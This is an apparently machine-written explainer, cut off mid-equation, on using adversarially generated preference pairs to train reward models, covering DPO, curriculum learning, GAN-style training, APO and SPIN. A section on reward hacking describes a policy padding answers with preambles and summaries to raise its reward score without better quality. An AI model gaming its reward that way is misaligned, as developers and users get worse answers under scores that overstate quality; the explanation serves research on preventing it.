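# Adversarially generated preference pairs as a training curriculum for language models

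## What are preference pairs, reward models and curricula?

Developers of chat assistants train their language models partly on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to give any prompt and response a score meant to predict human preference. The language model, called the policy, then learns to produce responses that score well. Ordinarily, the pairs come from whatever the policy happens to write. Some researchers instead have a model generate pairs or prompts that the current reward model or policy handles badly, so that the material gets harder as training goes on. This approach combines two older ideas, learning from preferences and curriculum learning.

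Training on preference pairs is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is now one of several training stages that follow a model's initial training on internet text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists it alongside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a checker can confirm, as in mathematics. Preference pairs are mostly used for qualities that these checkers miss, such as tone, style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

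### From two responses to a score

Given the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?", the policy might write two responses. Response A explains that the Sun lights half of the Moon, and that people on Earth see more or less of the lit half as the Moon orbits. Response B attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow, which is a common mistake (the shadow causes lunar eclipses). A labeller reads both and marks A as preferred, which makes them one preference pair.

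A lot of later work follows the process used to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to get preference pairs, because four ranked responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

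The labels are noisy. Two of these contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other labellers about 70% of the time. So when a reward model and a label disagree, the label may be wrong.

The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To turn two such numbers into a prediction about people, most developers use a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives A the score r(A) and B the score r(B), the predicted probability that people prefer A is

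exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. The prediction depends only on the margin, so scores of 2 and −1 give the same prediction as scores of 102 and 99. A reward score therefore means little until one compares it with another score for the same prompt.

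Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average loss, −log σ(margin), over the labelled pairs. Suppose the margin for the Moon pair is 3. The predicted probability that people prefer A is then about 0.95 and the loss is about 0.05, so training on this pair changes the model very little. At a margin of 0.2, the probability is about 0.55, barely better than chance, and the loss is about 0.6. At a margin of −3, the model scores the shadow story much higher, so the labeller's choice gets a probability of only about 0.05. The loss is then about 3, roughly sixty times the loss at a margin of 3.

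The strength of the correction to a pair's margin also follows this pattern, since it equals one minus the predicted probability, or about 0.05, 0.45 and 0.95 in the three cases. Pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong therefore dominate its training, which is the reason to look for them. But the formula doesn't distinguish the reward model's errors from the labeller's, so if the labeller had chosen the wrong response, the correction would be just as strong in the wrong direction.

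### Training the policy against the reward model

In the last stage, the policy generates responses to unlabeled prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For the Moon prompt, the policy should then produce responses like A more often.

With the score as the only target, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to rate highest, however odd. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the policy as it was when this stage began. The quantity to maximise, for prompt x and response y, is

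r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The second term is called the KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets the penalty's weight. If β is 0.1, for example, a response that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.3 from its score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is used to keep the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

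Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the last two stages, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model on them, although most of their comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained models. InstructGPT's pairs therefore consist of generated responses, and its reward model can be updated, but nobody chose the pairs for their difficulty or ordered them from easy to hard.

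Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does not need a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so this term cancels in the margin, which then depends only on the policy and its starting point. Developers can put this margin into the same loss, −log σ(margin), and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs without scoring new responses. For the Moon pair, training raises the probability of A relative to B, and the push is strongest when the policy still ranks them in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method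 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert, it caught on some months later, once developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models. Under DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a pair that exposes an error in the reward exposes an error in the policy itself.

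### Reward exploitation and the gold reward

A reward model stands in for human judgement, and a policy can raise its score without giving better answers. This is called reward exploitation or, more often, reward hacking. Suppose labellers tend to pick the longer of two answers because longer answers often contain more. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy learns to pad. It adds a preamble, a restatement of the question and a closing summary to its answer about the Moon, which raises the score without making the explanation clearer. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) class this sort of padding with the most common kind of reward hacking, in which the policy amplifies surface features that go along with high scores. They define reward hacking more strictly, requiring true quality to fall while the score rises.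 They write that this tends to happen when strong optimization leads the policy to responses that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples the reward model was trained on, where the score stops tracking quality.

Measuring this is difficult because it takes many human judgements to establish that quality has fallen while the score has risen. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of policy responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest and optimized policies against them.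 Because the gold model could score any response without further human judgements, they could track both its score and the smaller model's score throughout. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, which means the policy was exploiting the smaller model.

The gold model is usually much larger than the reward models trained on its labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains this as a way to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture. The imitation is imperfect because the gold model is itself a trained network with errors, and "quality" in these experiments means agreement with it. In the original set-up, its labels are also perfectly consistent, whereas human labellers disagree on a quarter of the pairs or more. Such experiments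 are therefore better evidence of how a reward model fails relative to a known standard than of how often people would notice the failure.

Researchers still use this arrangement. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have a gold model of 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs, then train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They study how much true reward can be gained from a given number of comparisons. In their theory, the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller, and this form fits their measurements closely. If the data are the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by a factor of only about 1.4. However, the derivation assumes that whoever picks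 the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. A generator that targets a reward model's errors breaks this assumption, so the result is a reason to choose pairs more carefully but doesn't show whether doing so works.

### Curriculum learning

In machine learning, a curriculum is training material given in a planned order, normally from easy to hard. The idea is older than the name, but the usual reference is *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009), which defines a curriculum as a sequence of weightings over the training examples. Easy examples carry most of the weight at first, harder ones gain weight step by step, and at the end the learner trains on the full target material. No example's weight may fall, so easy examples remain when harder ones are added. The variety of the material must also grow at each step.

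In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained small neural networks to sort images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, while the target set contained all kinds of each shape. Networks that spent the first 128 of at most 256 passes on the easy set, and then switched, made fewer errors on the target shapes than networks trained on the target set throughout. Because the first group had trained on more examples in total, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together, and it still did significantly worse than the one with the ordered material. In a second experiment, a model learned to score the next word in text from Wikipedia, first with the 5,000 most frequent words and then with 5,000 more on each pass, up to 20,000. It ended slightly ahead of a model trained on the full vocabulary from the start. The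 average log rank of the correct word, where lower is better, was 2.78 against 2.83, a small but statistically significant difference.

Bengio and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why the order of training examples matters even if the learner eventually sees all of them. The first is that a learner wastes less time if it doesn't see noisy or very hard examples before it can use them. The second is that a neural network can settle into many different solutions, and the early examples help determine which one. Starting with easy examples may reveal the broad shape of the loss landscape and lead the network to a better solution. The first hypothesis carries over fairly naturally to preference pairs. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) argues that pairs which are hard to tell apart are also more often mislabeled, so a reward model that starts with them starts with the least reliable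 part of its data.

Bengio and colleagues concede that a hard example can be more informative than an easy one, and they think it plausible that some curricula are useless for some tasks. *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* later reported faster learning and better final results with curricula on standard image collections, but sorting images is quite different from judging prose. The designers of the 2009 experiments also had to decide what counted as easy, and they set the pace arbitrarily. Bengio and colleagues suggested that a learner would do better to concentrate on examples near the limit of what it can already do, which would at least automate the pace.

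In an adversarial curriculum, a generator supplies the harder material by producing pairs or prompts that the current reward model or policy gets wrong. After each retraining, the generator starts again on the new model. The learner's current errors therefore determine the difficulty, whereas a hand-built curriculum uses rules set before training.

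## What makes a preference pair hard?

A reward model can fail on two kinds of preference pair. Researchers tend to call both "hard", although they need opposite treatment. In an ambiguous pair, the two responses are almost equally good, so even careful people disagree about which is better. In an adversarial pair, one response is clearly better, but the reward model scores the other one higher.

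These names are not standard, and many definitions of difficulty cover only ambiguity. *ABC-Align* (2026), for example, calls a test pair hard if its difference in true reward is below the median. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "difficult" and "ambiguous" for the same pairs.

The table below gives invented scores for responses to the earlier question of why the Moon has phases. True quality is on the same scale as the reward model's score. In each cell, the response labelled as preferred comes first.

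| Pair | True quality | Reward model's scores | Margin | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: a correct answer over a brief answer about the Earth's shadow | 2.0 / −1.0 | 2.0 / −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous: two correct answers, worded differently | 2.0 / 1.8 | 1.9 / 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial: a brief correct answer over a long, polished answer about the Earth's shadow | 2.0 / −1.0 | 0.0 / 3.0 | −3.0 | 0.95 |
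| Mislabelled: a brief answer about the Earth's shadow over a correct one | −1.0 / 2.0 | −1.0 / 2.0 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

In the adversarial row, the reward model has learned to favour length and polish, and the wrong answer is long and polished. In the mislabelled row, the reward model is right and the labeller made a mistake. The last two columns are the same for both rows.

### How strongly each pair pulls

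The weight is again one minus the predicted probability. It comes from the loss, −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), whose derivative with respect to the margin m is

−exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m)) = −(1 − σ(m)).

By the chain rule, the gradient for the reward model's parameters is then

−(1 − σ(m)) · [∇r(x, preferred) − ∇r(x, rejected)].

The bracketed term gives the direction that raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's, and 1 − σ(m) scales the size of the update. If the bracketed terms are similar in size, the adversarial pair produces an update about twenty times as large as the easy pair's (exp(3) ≈ 20.1), and the mislabelled pair produces an equally large update in the wrong direction.

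The ambiguous pair's weight of 0.45, nearly half that of the adversarial pair, overstates its value for training because its label is close to a coin toss. Suppose labellers choose the better response with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the true difference in quality. For the ambiguous pair, this probability is 0.55. A label for the better response raises the margin with a weight of 0.45, and a label for the other response lowers it with a weight of 0.55. If p is the chance that a labeller picks the better response and m is that response's margin, the average push on the margin is p − σ(m). This is 0.55 − 0.55, or zero, for the ambiguous pair and 0.95 − 0.05, or about 0.9, for the adversarial pair. Many labels on ambiguous pairs therefore add a lot of noise to training and hardly any correction, at least once the model has the small difference about right.

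A model can learn from ambiguous pairs, but it needs a lot of data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares learning from a set of true scores with learning from a version that has the same ranking but evenly spaced scores. The model ranked responses more accurately when it learned from the evenly spaced scores, especially in pairs whose original scores were closest. This advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. A small error in the learned scores can reverse the order of two responses with close scores, and more data makes such errors smaller.

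### Adversarial or mislabelled?

In ordinary datasets, a large negative margin seems to indicate a bad label more often than a misled reward model. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, in a different order each time, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, even though the models had trained on them. One pair, about how to study for a test, averaged −5.86. Another, in which both responses to a request for a running routine just asked what the user wanted, averaged 0.0027.

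Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 relabel a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. If GPT-4 was right, only about one in six of the lowest pairs was adversarial and the rest were mislabelled. Flipping the labels on the lowest-scoring training pairs also produced a better reward model. However, GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, such as favouring longer responses, and would then make the same mistakes on adversarial pairs. In that case, the true share of adversarial pairs could be higher than one in six.

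The effect of flipping labels depends on the data. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted a smaller and cleaner dataset by difficulty and flipped the labels on the hardest 40%. This didn't undo the harm those pairs did to training, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. The two findings are compatible, since the hardest 40% of a clean dataset must include many ambiguous pairs and many correct labels, which flipping would make wrong.

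Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example of how difficult it is to tell a hard pair from a mislabelled one. An outside reward model wrongly rejected the correct answer and scored the other response 6.2 points higher. The policy's own margin for the pair, under DPO, was −5.5. The natural measure of what the policy still has to learn is the difference between the two margins. Here it was 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the mislabelled pair looked extremely valuable for training.

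The proposed remedy is to take the absolute value of each margin before subtracting, which gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4's judgments matched the labels noticeably more often on pairs selected this way. But the result would be the same if the outside model had been right and the policy badly wrong. The filter therefore removes adversarial pairs along with mislabelled ones, and would discard much of what an adversarial generator is built to produce. Keeping the adversarial pairs safely requires independent evidence that their labels are correct.

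The margin also cannot reveal that a pair is hard when the labeller makes the same mistake as the reward model. If the labeller is also misled by the long answer about the Earth's shadow, the label and the reward model agree, the margin is +3 and the pair looks easy. This is a particular risk when another language model does the labelling, because it may have the same weakness as the reward model.

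### Measures of difficulty

The oldest measure of a pair's difficulty is how confident annotators are in their choice. Lin and colleagues used it in a preliminary study for Curriculum-RLAIF, their method for training reward models on labels from a language model. They took pairs of Reddit post summaries from an OpenAI dataset where, according to the paper, annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 9. They drew 500 random pairs at each of the levels 2, 4, 6 and 8 and checked two models against the human labels. The models were a 70-billion-parameter language model acting as the labeller and an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained conventionally on a language model's labels. Both agreed with the human labels less often as the annotators' confidence fell.

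Lin and colleagues conclude that hard pairs have more label noise and that conventional reward models generalize poorly to them. Both conclusions are plausible, but the human labels are also least reliable where the annotators were unsure. Suppose the humans are right on 60% of low-confidence pairs and the reward model on 90%, with independent errors. They would agree on only 58% of pairs (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), so the model would look barely better than chance. Some of the measured decline in accuracy therefore probably comes from errors in the human labels. Human confidence also doesn't identify adversarial pairs, since people can be entirely sure about a pair that the reward model gets wrong.

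In many datasets, a language model has rated every response, and the response with the higher rating becomes the preferred one. Pang and colleagues measure difficulty by the gap between the two ratings, which requires no extra computation. They examined two datasets, of about 61,000 and 7,000 pairs, and roughly half the pairs had a gap below 1.0, so close calls are common. But because the ratings also determine the label, the gap can never be negative. If a rating error reverses a pair, the label is wrong but the gap is still positive, so it doesn't reveal the error.

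An outside reward model can provide a similar measure for pairs without ratings. In the same preliminary study, Lin and colleagues found that the reward distance, |r(y₁) − r(y₂)|, under a pretrained 70-billion-parameter reward model rose with the annotators' confidence. They therefore use it in place of human judgement when they plot the difficulty of their training data. This distance tracks ambiguity on average, but the absolute value discards the sign, so a pair that the outside model ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin counts as very easy. Outside models also disagree with each other. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, examined pairs chosen to have the largest possible margin under one strong reward model. Some of these pairs had margins close to zero under a second reward model with a similar benchmark score.

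None of these measures takes into account the model being trained, whose margin determines how much weight a pair gets. The signed margin is the only quantity discussed so far that separates adversarial pairs from ambiguous ones, although it groups mislabelled pairs with the adversarial ones. In practice, researchers often use the margin to detect ambiguity. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) starts from a loss with a target that each margin should exceed, and lowers the target for pairs with small margins, which has much the same effect as treating the label as less certain. However, a margin can be small either because the responses are close or because the model hasn't learned the difference yet.

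This problem is clearest in DPO, where the implicit margin depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Before training, every pair has a margin of zero and looks ambiguous, so some training is needed to tell pairs apart. Deng and colleagues train a small model on a sample of the data and use it to compute margins for the rest. Gao, Li and colleagues train six models on random halves of the dataset and take each pair's average loss under the models that did not train on it. This loss reflects the sign of the margin, so easy pairs fall near zero, ambiguous ones near 0.69 (the loss at a margin of zero), and adversarial and mislabelled ones above that.

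Researchers disagree about whether to select pairs with small or large implicit margins. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with small margins because they produce larger gradients, while Deng and colleagues select pairs with large margins because their labels are more trustworthy. Both report gains from using about a tenth of the data. Deng and colleagues also found that implicit margins correlate only weakly with the margins from an external reward model, and some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative external margin. Two researchers who both choose "hard pairs" may therefore be training on quite different data, depending on which margin they use.

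All of these measures compare two responses and don't account for how demanding the prompt is. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) add prompt complexity as a second dimension. For each prompt, they sample ten responses and compute each response's perplexity, which measures how badly a separate language model predicts the text. A prompt's complexity is the standard deviation of the ten values. On 500 prompts, it correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of complexity. Its correlation with the score gap between the paired responses was only 0.12 on one dataset and 0.08 on another, so the two dimensions capture different things.

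Li and colleagues sorted pairs into a grid by prompt complexity and score gap, and tested an ordinary DPO model on each cell. Its win rate over the model it started from was 22.2 points lower on complex prompts with close responses than on simple prompts with clearly different ones. Among cells with the same score gap, the win rate differed by up to 15 points depending on prompt complexity. The complexity measure may not track difficulty well, since a request for a poem about the Moon allows very varied responses without being especially hard. The score gap is again an absolute value, so the grid has no cells for adversarial pairs either. Methods that generate prompts often use regret instead, which is the gap between the best reward attainable on a prompt and the reward the policy obtains.

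### Why difficulty has to be measured again

Some pairs are hard for almost any model. Gao, Li and colleagues recorded the training step after which DPO reliably ranked each of 300 held-out pairs correctly. They did 40 runs, training four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten different samples of data each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run. Deng and colleagues similarly found that the implicit margins of models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters agreed closely.

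Even when models share an order of difficulty, they can differ in how hard a pair can be before it stops helping. Gao, Li and colleagues trained models of three sizes on progressively more of a dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. Pairs between those two points helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. These figures are peaks of curves fitted to scattered results, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact percentages.

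The difficulty of adversarial pairs depends much more on the model than the difficulty of pairs in ordinary datasets does. The consistent order comes from ordinary datasets, where much of the difficulty presumably lies in close responses and doubtful labels, which are the same for every model. A pair that exploits one reward model's bias toward length may be easy for a reward model without that bias, and it becomes easy for the first model once training has corrected the error. The margin on the adversarial Moon pair might rise from −3 to 0.2 and then to 3. At 0.2, it would match the margin on the ambiguous pair, which will stay near 0.2 however long training continues. At 3, the Moon pair would have the small weight of an easy pair, and the model would have almost nothing left to learn from it, but a difficulty score from before training would still place it among the hardest in the dataset.

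Remeasuring difficulty during training takes extra computation. One method that Lin and colleagues tested splits the data into four stages and rescores all the remaining pairs with the reward model being trained before choosing each stage. The last quarter needs no choosing, so the rescoring takes 1 + ¾ + ½, or 2¼, passes over the data. Li and colleagues reduce the computation by remeasuring whole cells of their grid. After each stage, their self-paced method moves to the cell where the policy's loss on held-out pairs has just fallen most. On one dataset, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.82 with a fixed diagonal path through the grid, so the fixed path was a good approximation there.

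That may be because both methods take their pairs from a fixed collection. Remeasuring can change the order of existing pairs, but it can't add a pair that exposes a mistake the reward model has just started making. Suppose a reward model stops favouring length and starts favouring confident wording. If no pair in the collection sets confident wording against correctness, all its margins can look good while the new error goes unnoticed. To find that error, a person or a model has to write a new pair.

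## How does a game between generator and reward model produce harder pairs?

The simplest source of new pairs is the policy. Developers take a prompt that already has a good answer, have the current policy answer it too, and treat the existing answer as preferred, so the pairs need no further labeling. A reward model trained on these pairs learns what still separates the policy's responses from good ones. The policy then trains against the updated reward model and its responses improve, which makes the two answers in each new pair harder to tell apart.

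### Generative adversarial networks

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator G turns random noise z into an example, such as an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an example x is real. Both train on the same quantity, in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

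The discriminator raises this quantity by giving real examples high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The generator lowers it by producing examples that the discriminator rates as real. If an example has density p in the real data and g in the generator's output, the best discriminator maximises p · log D + g · log(1 − D), which gives D = p/(p + g). An example that is four times as common in the real data as in the generator's output therefore gets D = 0.8. When the generator matches the data exactly, D is ½ everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance.

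A later version, the Wasserstein GAN, is more stable. Its discriminator gives each example a score instead of a probability, and is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated examples. A limit on how fast the score can change between similar examples keeps the gap finite.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, applies the GAN idea to behaviour. The discriminator learns to tell a learner's actions from an expert's, and its output becomes the learner's reward. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action, so the discriminator is a reward model. An image generator can learn from gradients that pass back through the image, but gradients can't pass through a choice between discrete words. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the discriminator's score.

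### Adversarial Preference Optimization

In *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), which appeared in the Findings of ACL in 2024, Cheng, Yang and colleagues turned RLHF into a game of this kind, called APO. As a policy trains, its responses move out of distribution for the reward model. The usual remedy is to collect new human labels. APO instead updates the reward model with reference answers, which the paper calls golden. With π for the policy, π₀ for its starting point and r for the reward model, the objective is

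min over r, max over π: E[r(x, policy's response)] − E[r(x, golden answer)],

subject to KL[π ‖ π₀] < η₁ and KL[P ‖ Q] < η₂.

The policy raises its expected reward, while the reward model widens the gap between the scores it gives to golden answers and to the policy's responses. The first constraint keeps the policy near its starting point. The second makes the reward model keep fitting human preferences during the game by holding its prediction, Q, close to P, the true probability that people prefer one response to another.

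With the policy held fixed, the reward model maximises the average of r(golden) − r(sample), which is the margin of a preference pair in which the golden answer is the preferred response. This objective can grow without limit, and it weights every pair equally. For stability, Cheng and colleagues replaced it with the usual ranking loss, −log σ(margin), which gives more weight to pairs that the policy has made close in score than to easy ones.

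The second constraint also becomes a ranking loss. KL[P ‖ Q] equals −H(P) − E[log Q], where the entropy H(P) doesn't depend on the reward model. On labelled human pairs, the remaining term is the ordinary loss for training a reward model. The practical loss is therefore

ranking loss on golden–sample pairs + β₂ · ranking loss on human pairs.

Golden answers cost more to collect than comparisons, so there are usually fewer golden–sample pairs. Cheng and colleagues found that β₂ had to be fairly large to prevent overfitting to them. Each round has four steps:

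1. The policy answers every prompt that has a golden answer, and each response forms a pair with that answer.
2. The reward model trains on these pairs and the human pairs while the policy stays fixed.
3. The policy answers a separate set of prompts, and the reward model scores its responses.
4. The policy trains on the scored responses, by DPO or another method, while the reward model stays fixed.

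### Two rounds of the game

Suppose the golden answer to the Moon question correctly describes the lit half and the orbit, while the policy at first attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow. The scores in this example are invented.

| Stage | Policy's response | Golden score | Response's score | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Earth's shadow | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Round 1, reward model updated | Earth's shadow | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
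| Round 1, policy updated | Correct but vague | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Round 2, reward model updated | Correct but vague | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Round 2, policy updated | Correct and complete | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

Each update of the reward model widens the margin, and each update of the policy narrows it again, to 0.8 in the first round and 0.2 in the second. The reward model's updates also widen the margin by less, adding 2.5 in the first round and 0.7 in the second.

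The final pair is ambiguous because it consists of two good answers in different words, and it has the same margin and weight as the ambiguous pair in the earlier table. In this run, the pairs became harder only because the policy's responses came closer to the golden answer in quality.

The loop can produce adversarial pairs too. Suppose the policy had learned in the first round to pad its vague answer, and the reward model scored the padded version 3.0 and the golden answer 2.0. The margin would be −1.0, the weight would be 0.73, and the label would be correct. The next update would reduce the reward for padding. But the game doesn't direct the policy towards such errors in particular, because the policy can also raise its reward by writing a better answer.

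### What APO achieved

Cheng and colleagues experimented with two now-dated models, Alpaca and a similarly fine-tuned LLaMA-2, both with 7 billion parameters. They used the Helpful and Harmless dataset of dialogues, assigning about 20,000 prompts to the reward model and 66,000 to the policy. GPT-4 supplied most of the golden answers. The table shows each reward model's accuracy and calibration error on human-labelled test pairs. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's predicted probabilities and how often people actually preferred a response.

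| Reward model | Test accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, human pairs only | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| APO, round 1 | 66.73% | 0.033 |
| APO, round 2 | 67.07% | 0.025 |
| APO, round 3 | 67.56% | 0.031 |
| Round 1 without the human-preference term | 56.58% | 0.167 |

More than 80% of the total gain came in the first round, when the policy's responses came from the original Alpaca, which had not yet trained against any of these reward models. Most of the gain therefore came from adding golden–sample pairs, not from the policy's adaptation. The next two rounds added 0.34 and 0.49 points. With about 4,700 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is roughly 0.7 points, so these later gains are weak evidence, although accuracy on a validation set also rose each round.

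If the later reward models had improved just as much on fresh responses from the original Alpaca, harder pairs would not have been the cause, but Cheng and colleagues did not run this control. They did find that further training without any golden–sample pairs barely helped (63.53%). A reward model trained on the human labels for all 86,000 prompts reached 72.34%, so the golden answers produced about half the improvement that the additional human labels did.

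Without the human-preference term, the reward model's accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the model was too poor to train a policy. It had learned to tell golden answers from Alpaca's responses, which is a different task from predicting human preferences. The way the golden answers were produced may have made them especially easy to identify. OpenAI's content filter blocked about 5,000 requests to GPT-4, and Cheng and colleagues used one of a few stock refusals as the answer to each failed request. A reward model can recognise a stock refusal without judging whether it is a good answer.

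APO normally trains a new reward model from the base LLaMA in every round. When Cheng and colleagues instead kept updating the same one, the policy had the highest average score of any method in the second round, but training failed to align it in the third. The reward model's accuracy barely changed across the three rounds (64.17%, 63.61% and 64.23%), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Its calibration error, however, rose from 0.057 to 0.087 and then 0.093.

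The policies also improved. After one round of DPO with an APO reward model, the LLaMA-2 policy beat its starting point in 74.2% of comparisons, against 68.9% with the baseline reward model. It lost about 14.9% with either reward model. GPT-4 was both the main source of golden answers and a judge, which may have biased the results towards APO, but a small human evaluation on 100 prompts also favoured APO.

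Cheng and colleagues conclude that golden answers are more useful in APO than as examples to imitate. This held for DPO but not for rejection sampling, the only method they ran for three rounds. Rejection sampling trains the policy on its own highest-scoring responses. After one round with APO, it scored 1.27 under a separate reward model, while imitating the golden answers scored 1.70.

APO thus uses generated pairs and updates its reward model. The pairs should get harder as the policy improves, but the paper reports no margins to confirm this, and APO has no rule for ordering the pairs from easy to hard.

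### When golden answers stop being better

APO always labels the golden answer as better than the policy's response. This is reasonable when GPT-4 is compared with an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, but the labels become less accurate as the policy improves.

Let p again be the chance that the golden answer is better. If labellers chose it with probability p, the average push on the margin would be p − σ(m), as before. Under the golden-answer rule, the push is always 1 − σ(m), whatever p is. If p falls to 0.5, half the labels are wrong, and more data won't cancel the errors because they all favour the same source. The reward model can then fit the labels only by finding something other than quality that separates the two sources, such as length or phrasing.

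If the policy matches the reference, even those clues disappear. A response is equally likely to come from either source, so every margin d is as common as −d. The average loss for such a pair of margins is ½[−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)], which is lowest at d = 0. Training on these pairs therefore pulls all scores together and can erase real differences in quality that the reward model learned earlier. In APO, the human pairs counteract this. If the policy becomes better than the reference, most of the labels are wrong.

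In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained smaller "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its text. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a discriminator with a ranking loss, always labelling the teacher's response as preferred. On the main test set, with GPT-4o as judge, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 and the teacher 51.7. The difference is too small to show that the student was better, but with scores this close, there is little reason to assume that the teacher's response is better in every pair.

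*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that labelling all expert text good and all policy text bad encourages the discriminator to judge style. It instead labels policy responses good if their final answer matches the expert's, and adds expert solutions with deliberate errors as bad examples. Style then no longer reveals the label, but a response with the right final answer can still contain faulty reasoning.

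### Self-play fine-tuning

The game can also run without a separate reward model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which starts from a policy already trained to imitate a set of human answers. The policy answers the same prompts again, and the next version learns to prefer the human answers over these responses. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous version as the starting point. The new version then generates the next responses, so one language model serves in turn as discriminator and generator.

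Chen and colleagues prove that training has reached its optimum once the policy's distribution matches the data, for the reason given above: the two sources have become interchangeable. They also derive how each ideal update changes the policy:

new probability ∝ old probability · (data probability / old probability)^(1/λ),

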